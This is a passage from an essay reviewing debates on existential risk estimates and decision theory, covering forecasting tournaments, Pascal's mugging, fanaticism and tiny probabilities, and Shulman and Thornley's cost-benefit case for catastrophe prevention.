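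Experts and superforecasters had both been too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so, and the two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Individual forecasters did better than a sample of the educated public, but were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so we cannot yet use the results to decide whether to believe the experts' 6% estimate of extinction risk or the superforecasters' 1%. The next large batch of answers is due in 2030.

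Recent surveys have not narrowed the range. Before a 2026 summit on existential security, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Another comment on the survey noted that people who think the danger is exaggerated are unlikely to attend such a summit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes 89 people at a Harvard event in March 2026, whose median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. They too had chosen to attend, and an estimate that can rise by 20 points during one event is too unstable to count as a measurement. Coleman and colleagues found a median of 5% among ordinary Americans, which is closer to the estimates of the tournament's experts than either group's median is.

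People who disagree about the level of risk can still agree about what to do. Hadshar reports that when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among risks, both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI.

### When a reassuring analysis is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader should not simply adopt this number, because it is the probability of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

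P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report's argument might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk. This makes the total risk about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

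Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Ord and colleagues also describe a flaw that other researchers found in the safety case for a real experiment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists had reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time without destroying planets or stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this argument overlooks a selection effect. Even if such collisions often destroyed planets, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had survived. The same effect weakens the track record as evidence about natural risks. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it and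 still found the risk from the collider to be below one in a trillion per year.

The possibility of error matters most when the estimated risk is very low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is that reliable, so almost all of the remaining risk must come from the chance that the argument is wrong.

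Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a mistake can generally be in either direction, but when an estimate is close to zero, the true figure can be only slightly lower. By the same reasoning, doubts about an argument for near-certain doom should lower the estimate. For estimates in the middle, such as Bostrom's 10–20%, allowing for a small chance of error makes little difference.

Another objection is that no argument could ever prove anything safe. One answer is that several independent arguments can reduce the chance of error, since all of them would have to fail. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, took this approach. Its first argument was that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate. The second was that any that did not evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and they would be dangerous only if they lost it. The third was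 that, even if both of these arguments failed, the survival of dense stars showed that any black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth.

Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, which is the weak point of their formula. If that probability is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the overall risk in their example is only two in a billion. We therefore can't use the formula to calculate a reliable larger estimate, though it is a good reason to distrust a tiny one.

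### Are the estimates good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes matters worse for forecasters. Forecasters can't use a model to estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who allows for that error ultimately has to guess. Their essay is about AI, but much of it applies to any unprecedented danger.

They describe three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. She could count similar events, but nothing similar to human extinction by AI has happened. She could derive the figure from a theory, as forecasters do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Or she could rely on her own judgement, but then her estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers" unless her record gives us reason to trust them.

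They then argue that a past record cannot do this for rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But because such events almost never happen, showing that the first forecaster was better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method and around a trillion under another.

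Their conclusion also depends on the political principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) had already answered part of this argument. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers warned against launching it, although they had no large statistical trials. Officials often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies to the essay directly and defends probabilities as one aid to policy among others.

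A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the uncertainty also applies to their own position. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. They place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a ban but a much weaker objection to stockpiling vaccines. But their argument does undermine Bostrom's kind of calculation. If informed people cannot tell whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%, they can hardly claim to detect a change of a millionth of a percentage point.

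### Asteroids, where the numbers are best

Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if forecasters were accurate. To judge what difference a policy would make, a policymaker has to compare the risk with the policy to the risk without it. For asteroids, that baseline is the natural risk of an impact. If she assumed instead that people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for the Earth, she would find a risk near zero and might cancel the defences that made it so low. For AI there is no obvious baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

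Asteroid defence should therefore be the easiest case for Bostrom's method. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact, or one in ten million per century. Greaves and MacAskill's proposed search would cost $1.2 billion and remove a risk of about 1 in 300 billion, which is one thirty-thousandth of the risk per century. Astronomers have already found nearly all of the largest asteroids that come near the Earth, so the search would remove only part of the small remaining risk.

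Any estimate of how much risk an asteroid search removes must include a guess about whether people could act on a warning. In 2022 a NASA mission that cost about $325 million crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by roughly half an hour. But an asteroid 10 kilometres wide has around 240,000 times the volume of Dimorphos.

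A system for deflecting asteroids could also be misused. In 1994 Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could push another one towards it. If a deflection system had even a one-in-100-billion chance of causing extinction this way over the next century, it would add three times as much risk as the search for asteroids removes. Misuse seems very unlikely, since it could take years, other astronomers might notice, and a country capable of it would have easier ways to attack its enemies. But nobody can say whether the chance is one in 100 billion or one in a quadrillion. It seems sensible to search now and build a deflection system only if the search finds a threat, although that could leave too little time to deflect a large asteroid.

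### Cluelessness and unawareness

Not every unknown side effect matters. Helping a stranger across the road slightly delays traffic, which changes when some couples conceive and could eventually lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so could walking past. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that when we have no reason to expect such effects from one choice more than the other, they cancel out in expectation. Ord and colleagues make a similar argument about the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world.

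Greaves is more troubled by what she calls complex cluelessness, where we have definite reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Giving people bed nets, for example, saves children from malaria, but it also affects the size of the population, which could help or harm later generations. Asteroid deflection has the same structure, because protection and misuse are both foreseeable. If the reasonable probabilities for misuse range from one in a quadrillion to one in 100 billion, building the system has positive expected value at some of them and negative expected value at others. We then can't decide by maximising expected value until somebody picks a number, and that choice may be arbitrary.

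Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) that we are also unaware of many possible outcomes, or can describe them only vaguely, so we cannot assign them even rough probabilities. Someone assessing technology in 1900, for example, could not have considered nuclear winter. DiGiovanni thinks we have no good reason to assume that the outcomes we have missed cancel out, because the ones we have thought of are not a random sample. If he is right, the expected value of most attempts to improve the far future is indeterminate, neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

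This is a serious challenge to precise comparisons between projects. It is less convincing as a reason for indifference to extinction, because a person can have strong reasons to prevent an engineered plague without considering the far future. But those reasons would not give prevention the astronomical priority that Bostrom gives it.

### How influence fades

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, grants that we can affect the probability of survival and asks how long the effect will last. Suppose a project saves humanity this century. A later catastrophe might kill everyone anyway, after which the project makes no further difference. Tarsney calls anything that wipes out the difference in this way a nullifying event. If such events occur at a constant rate of r per year, the chance that the project still matters after t years is

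e⁻ʳᵗ.

In his model of space settlement, spending a million dollars breaks even when the project has about a 0.0135% chance per year of ceasing to matter, which is the 1.34% per century that Thorstad starts from. At that rate, the project has an 87% chance of still mattering after 1,000 years, 26% after 10,000 and about one in 700,000 after 100,000. The expected value can still be large because the number of settled worlds grows quickly while that chance falls.

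Tarsney also assumes that a million dollars would raise the probability that humanity survives by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or two chances in 100 trillion. To get this figure, he supposes that if all of humanity spent the next thousand years working only on its survival, it could raise that probability by at least one percentage point. He then gives the million dollars a proportional share of that increase. The figure is probably cautious, since the first people to work on a neglected problem tend to achieve more than the last. But it is still an assumption, and no one has measured how much a million dollars changes the risk of extinction.

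When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r and about space settlement, preventing extinction has the higher expected value by a wide margin. On some plausible worldviews, though, almost all of that value comes from very small probabilities that humanity will settle other star systems and that little will disturb it for a very long time.

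## Whether tiny chances of vast value should decide

Suppose a donor can either save a million lives for certain or buy a 10⁻²⁰ chance of securing a future with 10⁵⁰ lives. If the gamble fails, her money achieves nothing.

- Certain rescue: 1 × 10⁶ = 10⁶ lives.
- Gamble: 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁵⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

The gamble has 10²⁴ times the expected value of the alternative, but it is almost certain to fail. Someone who had taken it every second since the Big Bang would have less than a 0.5% chance of having won even once.

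Bostrom's 2013 calculation produces the same numbers once his 1% chance of the largest future is included. Anyone who accepts his whole argument must also accept fanaticism, which in decision theory means preferring a tiny chance of a vast enough good to any certain modest good. Greaves and MacAskill consider this commitment to fanaticism one of the strongest objections to their own view.

### Pascal's mugging

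The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the best-known example in 2007. In his example, according to EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless the victim pays. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the idea into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the French philosopher who had argued that a chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to bet that God exists.

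A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back many times its value the next day. Pascal refuses, because the more the man promises, the less likely he is to have the money. The mugger then claims magic powers that can produce any finite number of happy days. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise, however large. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 10¹⁸ days. The offer is worth 100 days in expectation, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

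Pascal may be wrong to settle on a probability before he hears how much the mugger promises. If his confidence fell as fast as the promises grew, no offer would tempt him. This is a good defence against a mugger, who can choose whatever number he needs. It helps less against Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom bases his estimates of the size of the future on astronomy.

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gets the same result without magic. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes his beer is also developing the only vaccine, and it will lose its electricity unless someone buys one more £2 pint. The descendant gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real, and the pint a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference if it is. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives at stake,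 the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Even if humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early for some other reason, the pint still saves a tenth of a life, or about 2,000 days. (Balfour's mugger says 200.)

The mugger adds that every choice is like this. Driving to one supermarket might cause a collision with an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. The descendant can invent an equally silly story about the other supermarket, but the two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, and someone who maximises expected value would have to choose where to shop based on even the smallest difference.

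Bostrom's largest claims in 2013 depend on extremely small chances. He did not resolve this problem or the harder one of infinite values. Any chance of an infinite good has infinite expected value, so a 50% chance of one scores no higher than a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad questions whether people could ever create infinite value, since the space we can reach is finite. But someone who maximises expected value could ignore the possibility only if she were certain that they couldn't.

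### Three bad options

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that every rule for weighing tiny chances of vast value, not only expected value, has a severe drawback.

In one thought experiment, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

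Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but together they are a disaster. There are three ways to respond:

- *Timidity*: she refuses some swap, so at that point no increase in the payoff, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- *Recklessness*: she accepts them all, and gives up a sure thing for an almost non-existent chance. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- *Non-transitivity*: she denies that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. She can then approve of every swap and still prefer her first ticket to her last.

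A short proof shows that these are the only options. She can start with any certain good. If she isn't timid, there is always a better prospect with a slightly lower chance of a larger payoff. She can repeat this step until the chance is as close to zero as she likes. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so she is reckless.

This doesn't quite commit her to the donor's gamble, because recklessness requires only that some finite payoff be large enough. It takes about 46,000 cuts of 0.1% to bring the probability from certainty down to 10⁻²⁰. If the payoff grew tenfold with each cut, a million lives would become 10⁴⁶⁰³⁵. The donor is offered only 10⁵⁰ lives, an increase of about 0.2% per cut. She could accept all of the devil's swaps and still reasonably turn down swaps with so small an increase.

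The consequences of timidity are worse than they first appear. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Under a timid rule, this might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose a win saves 10,000 lives instead, except that one win in a hundred goes wrong and saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes in all, a win that goes wrong saves nobody, so the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. Every change was an improvement, yet under the timid rule the last raffle is no better than the first.

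Recklessness also has absurd consequences. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected value is infinite, but it always pays a finite amount. Someone who maximises expected value would therefore swap her winnings for another go, however much she had won. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless rule has a similar problem, unless it violates the principle that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

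Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If they would give up any guaranteed finite lifespan for a tiny chance of a long enough finite life, they must also give it up for the same chance of living for ever. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. These people spend nearly everything on looking for it instead of building a utopia, and they never stop, because they never become completely certain that it is impossible.

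Giving priority to infinite value might not change much in practice for now, because the best way to pursue it may be to help civilisation survive and flourish, which is roughly what Bostrom recommends. But the reasons for acting would become very strange. For example, the main reason to give up smoking would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to make your life infinitely good, and avoiding lung cancer would matter far less.

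People who are unsure which rule is right may still end up reckless. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who uses expected utility to combine the moral theories she finds credible, and who prefers one option to another if every theory ranks it higher. Her overall measure of value is then a weighted sum of the theories' measures. If one theory puts no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, so even the slightest belief in a reckless theory makes her reckless. They suggest this might be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

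### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option. He compares giving $2,000 to a malaria charity, which will certainly save one life, with funding research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson's own intuition favours the malaria charity, but he doesn't trust it because people often judge small probabilities badly. In one study, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

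One of Wilkinson's arguments is much like the devil's swaps. Another concerns what happens when all the stakes grow in proportion. Suppose the donor would keep the million certain lives whatever prize the 10⁻²⁰ gamble offered. If she would give up a single certain life for some prize at those odds, then multiplying both the certain good and the prize by a million reverses her choice, and Wilkinson sees no reason why it should. If she would keep even the most trivial certain good, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, where no prize at the lower one beats a trivial prize at the higher one.

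His last argument is about events that nobody can affect. The donor cares about the total value of the world, including its past, and she doesn't know how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley. Saving a million lives for certain will lift the total above a given level only if the total would otherwise fall in a narrow band just below that level. If her uncertainty is spread widely enough, the gamble is at least as likely as the certain rescue to reach any given level. It is hard to deny that such an option is better, so she should gamble. Yet she knows that if she first spent years on archaeology and found out how well life went there, she would refuse the gamble whatever the answer. Wilkinson calls this deeply irrational.

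However, the uncertainty has to be enormous. For the kind of distribution Wilkinson uses, its width must be roughly the certain good divided by the chance of winning. For our donor that is 10²⁶ lives, and nobody's uncertainty about the Indus Valley is that wide. Wilkinson cites Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about how many planets are inhabited is wide enough for chances of at least one in a billion, and probably for much lower ones. He adds that giving *some* credence to a still wider distribution is enough. That may be right, but the conclusion would again depend mostly on a very small probability.

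### Ignoring the smallest chances

The simplest way to keep tiny chances of vast value from deciding what to do is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it.

Smith argues that nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so any workable rule must allow a margin of error. That includes the rule that we may ignore events with zero probability. Wilkinson replies that a rule letting us ignore tiny chances would need a margin too. If we may ignore chances below one in a billion, we may also ignore those below two in a billion, and so on until we may ignore everything. The version that Smith seems to prefer lets the threshold vary with the choice, which leaves room for fanaticism.

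Monton argues that maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but that each of us lives only once, and not long enough for very unlikely gambles to pay off. Wilkinson thinks this is reasonable for choices about one's own life, but points out that many people's choices together determine how well the world goes. Yet even if all 8 billion of us took the donor's gamble once, the chance that anyone would win would be less than one in 10 billion. Wilkinson's reply works only if there are vastly more decision-makers, and he thinks the universe may well contain infinitely many.

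Ignoring chances below a threshold also has technical problems. Any outcome can be divided into versions so specific that each is extremely unlikely, and a person who ignored them all would have nothing left to consider. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each option, except to break ties. But their rule still ranks a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives no higher than a chance of creating one life if the first is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

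Petra Kosonen argues that ignoring tiny probabilities protects us from muggers but does not defeat longtermism. In one of her examples, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless one of a million defence systems stops it. Each system has a 1-in-200,000 chance of success, so firing them all gives a 99.3% chance of saving everyone. But if each operator ignores chances below 1 in 100,000, nobody fires. To avoid this, the operators have to consider what they can do as a group. Then anyone whose small effort is part of a large one can do the same, including people who work on existential risk.

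### A ceiling on value

Another response is to deny that value keeps growing with the number of lives. Suppose it levels off at the equivalent of a trillion lives. The donor's gamble is then worth at most 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹² = 10⁻⁸ lives, so she should save the million. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point could still be worth up to 10 billion lives. With a ceiling on value, preventing extinction can therefore remain important without tiny reductions in risk taking priority.

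But if lives anywhere count towards the ceiling, then the value of what we do here depends on what happened elsewhere. If we discovered that countless people had flourished in distant galaxies long ago, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would become nearly worthless. A ceiling can also favour long shots. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but they can't rule out that an earlier generation faked them. They must choose between an option that benefits everyone alive if the records are true and one that benefits only a few people if the records are false. If the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that the first option adds almost nothing, so it may be better to choose the second, even though fraud is unlikely.

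A limit on how *bad* things can get is even harder to believe, because it would mean that once there was enough torture in the world, adding more would hardly matter.

### Aversion to risk

Many people would refuse the gamble simply because it is so risky. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. It scores an option by taking the value of its worst outcome and adding the increase in value at each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes a 50% chance count as 25%.

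Even this much caution is not enough for the donor. Her chance of 10⁻²⁰ counts as 10⁻⁴⁰, so the gamble scores

10⁻⁴⁰ × 10⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰ lives,

which still beats a million. With r(p) = p³ she would refuse, but a prize above 10⁶⁶ lives would change her mind. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, risk aversion of this kind prevents recklessness only if value also has a ceiling.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has argued, however, that risk-averse longtermists may have to favour *hastening* extinction. A long future could contain vast misery, and risk aversion means giving extra weight to the worst possibilities.

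Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it does, there is a 90% chance of a good future, worth +1, and a 10% chance of a terrible one, worth −8. Extinction is worth 0. Raising the chance of survival to 81% increases the expected value from 0.080 to 0.081. With r(p) = p², the scores are:

- At 80%: −8 + (0.92² × 8) + (0.72² × 1) = −0.710.
- At 81%: −8 + (0.919² × 8) + (0.729² × 1) = −0.712.

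So for the risk-averse person, making survival more likely makes things slightly worse.

The result depends on how bad the terrible future is. The reversal disappears if that future is valued at −7, although with r(p) = p³ it begins at about −5.5. If there were no terrible futures, risk aversion would strengthen the case for survival by raising the value of the extra percentage point from 0.010 to 0.016. Pettigrew's argument is therefore most serious for people who already think survival is only slightly better than extinction.

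### Is the chance really tiny?

Defenders of existential risk reduction often reply that none of this applies to them, because the risk is not tiny. The median estimates discussed earlier for the chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100 range from 1% to 25%. But these are estimates of the risk, not of the chance that a particular effort will prevent it. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's estimates and gives a single donor a proportional share of the pandemic programme.

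| What it measures | Probability |
|---|---|
| Total risk by 2100 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 4 |
| Effect of a $250 billion pandemic programme | 1 in 2.2 million |
| Effect of a $1.2 billion asteroid search | 1 in 300 billion |
| Effect of a $100 gift to the pandemic programme | 1 in 5.5 quadrillion |

For the total risk, the reply succeeds. Nobody is being mugged if she worries about a 1% chance of extinction.

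This reply mostly succeeds for the pandemic programme too. People fasten their seat belts for a five-mile drive, when their chance of dying is smaller than the programme's chance of making a difference. But the argument also depends on the chance that the future will be vast. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, the programme does more good than the best present-day charities only if humanity might settle space or create digital minds. If those futures are extremely unlikely, the worry about fanaticism returns. The asteroid search depends on them even more, and its own chance of making a difference is much smaller.

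The worry is greatest for the single donor, whose $100 has less chance of preventing extinction than Balfour's pint of beer. The EA Forum's entry on the mugging replies that working on such causes is no more a mugging than voting is. A single vote almost never decides an election, but we don't usually think voters are fanatical. The comparison is fair if the donor is one of many whose combined donations have a reasonable chance of working. It doesn't justify the gamble at the start of this section, because about 10¹⁸ donors would have to take it to reach even a combined 1% chance of success. That is over 100 million times as many people as are alive today.

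## The cost-benefit case that counts only present people

A government that cared only about its living citizens could avoid nearly all the disputes described so far, including those over people who may never exist, how long humanity will last, and how to weigh tiny chances of vast value. It would still want to prevent a plague that might kill most of them, and would need to decide how much to spend on prevention.

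Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to make decisions about crash barriers and air pollution. The method compares a policy's costs with the money value of its benefits. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They agree with Bostrom that governments should do much more about such dangers, but they think his argument is the wrong basis for a democratic government's policy.

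### Extreme sacrifice for minute cuts in risk

Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument would require too much sacrifice from living people. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, a government should accept almost any burden on people alive today in return for a tiny cut in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that pose even very small risks. It might build underground colonies whose residents never see the outside world and train to rebuild civilisation. It would fund these measures by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and sustain it.

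RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), for example, assumes that three quadrillion people could still be born and that each life is worth only $50,000, so human extinction would cost $150 quintillion. It would then be worth spending up to $750 trillion a year, over nine times the world economy, to prevent an asteroid strike. This sum implies an annual risk of about 1 in 200,000, which is far too high for an asteroid that could kill everyone. At the one-in-a-billion risk that Ord and colleagues cite, the figure falls to $150 billion. But Bostrom's numbers lead to an excessive sum without any such mistake. He values cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, a change nobody could detect, at 100 million lives. Even at $50,000 a life, a government should pay $5 trillion for it.

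### The American calculation

Officials put a price on safety using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay for small cuts in their own risk. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, Sunstein gives the example of workers who receive an extra $600 a year for facing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such workers receive $6 million in total, and on average one dies, so the value of a statistical life is $6 million. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

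Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a higher threshold than the 10 million deaths in Bostrom and Ćirković's book. They propose that the United States fund a package of measures for ten years.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences in the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
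| A "Nucleic Acid Observatory" that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A bigger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume the package would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

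- If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
- 0.00055 × 330 million Americans = 181,500 lives.
- 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.
- If all the benefit arrives after ten years, and officials discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

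The package passes the test, with benefits about 1.6 times its cost. It costs around $1,200 per American over the decade. Roughly 80% of the years of life it saves go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package would pass even without counting children born during the decade. The calculation excludes benefits to people in other countries and the chance of preventing a smaller disaster.

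Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut in risk, and using it would raise the ratio to about 8. Also using the Department of Transportation's main figure of $11.8 million would raise it to nearly 14, and adding a discount rate of 3% would raise it to just over 20. Most of that rise comes from the size of the cut in risk, the input for which they have the least evidence.

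### Where the 17% comes from

The chapter puts the risk of a global catastrophe over the next century at 17% or more, using Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%.

If the risk is constant, this comes to 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

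These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics are for existential catastrophes, some of which might kill few people, for instance if AI systems took permanent control but left humanity alive. A plague that killed 6 billion people, however, might not be existential. The nuclear figure is based on the assumption that a full-scale war would kill 5 billion people, mostly by ruining harvests. Shulman expects fewer deaths than the study behind that assumption estimates, though still billions.

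The $646 billion calculation does not use the 17% figure. That figure matters because it makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points look easy, at about a twentieth of the risk in the decade. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, or about 0.13% per decade, so a cut of 0.1 points would eliminate over three-quarters of the decade's risk. They also gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or about 1.2% per decade. Their implied figure for 5 billion deaths must lie between the two.

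To defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match ours in everything we know and vary in everything we don't. They claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one of every thousand of these worlds. They call this a low bar, and it may be, but the thought experiment only restates the claim in a form easier to picture. On their cautious assumptions, the package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points, or by 0.025 points with the $11.8 million figure and the 3% rate.

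An outside estimate of cost is of little help. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* puts the annual cost of reducing the probability of extinction by 0.01% at between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion. Shulman and Thornley's package works out at $4 billion a year for each 0.01 percentage points, near the bottom of that range. The range is based on two examples, one of which is asteroid defence. AI Impacts puts the whole asteroid risk at only 0.0001% per century, so eliminating it would achieve only a hundredth of the 0.01% reduction.

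The pandemic measures have a much firmer case, which Shulman and Thornley make only in a footnote. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the annual risk is around 1%. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. A government could therefore justify nearly all of the package's cost from the observed frequency of pandemics, without forecasting an unprecedented event.

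### Discounting over ten years

Discounting was fatal to Bostrom's calculation, but it matters much less over ten years. The chapter takes its rates from a 2008 account of American practice, in which the Environmental Protection Agency used 2% and 3%, and the White House office that reviews regulations asked for 3% and 7%. The package's benefit is worth $1.04 trillion at 2% and $646 billion at 7%. The package would fail the cost-benefit test only at rates above about 12%.

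These rates partly reflect the return the money could earn elsewhere, so even someone who rejects pure time preference can accept some discounting.

### Putting a price on mass death

The extra pay workers get for slightly riskier jobs can be used to value the package, even though the catastrophes it guards against could kill most of humanity, because it cuts each American's risk only slightly, by about 1 in 1,800 over ten years. That is a smaller cut per year than the 1 in 10,000 often used in surveys of what people would pay. The method would break down if the catastrophe were certain. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans would be valued at over $2 quadrillion, about 80 times what their economy produces in a year, and they could not pay that much.

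A death in a catastrophe might also be worse than a death in a road accident. Official guidance in the United States and Britain has recommended placing a higher value on preventing cancer deaths than accidental deaths, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant, and Shulman and Thornley suggest the same for deaths in a nuclear winter. Some official health bodies use lower values. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit is $412 billion, so the package only just passes the cost-benefit test. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the benefit would be $206 billion and the package would fail, although its best parts might still pass.

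Richard Posner met a stranger problem when he applied cost-benefit analysis to these dangers in *Catastrophe* (2004). According to Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, Posner was concerned with risks that could end advanced civilisation, humanity or all life on Earth. In a talk that Reason reported, he priced a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans:

(100 million × $7 million) + $300 trillion for pain and suffering = $1 quadrillion.

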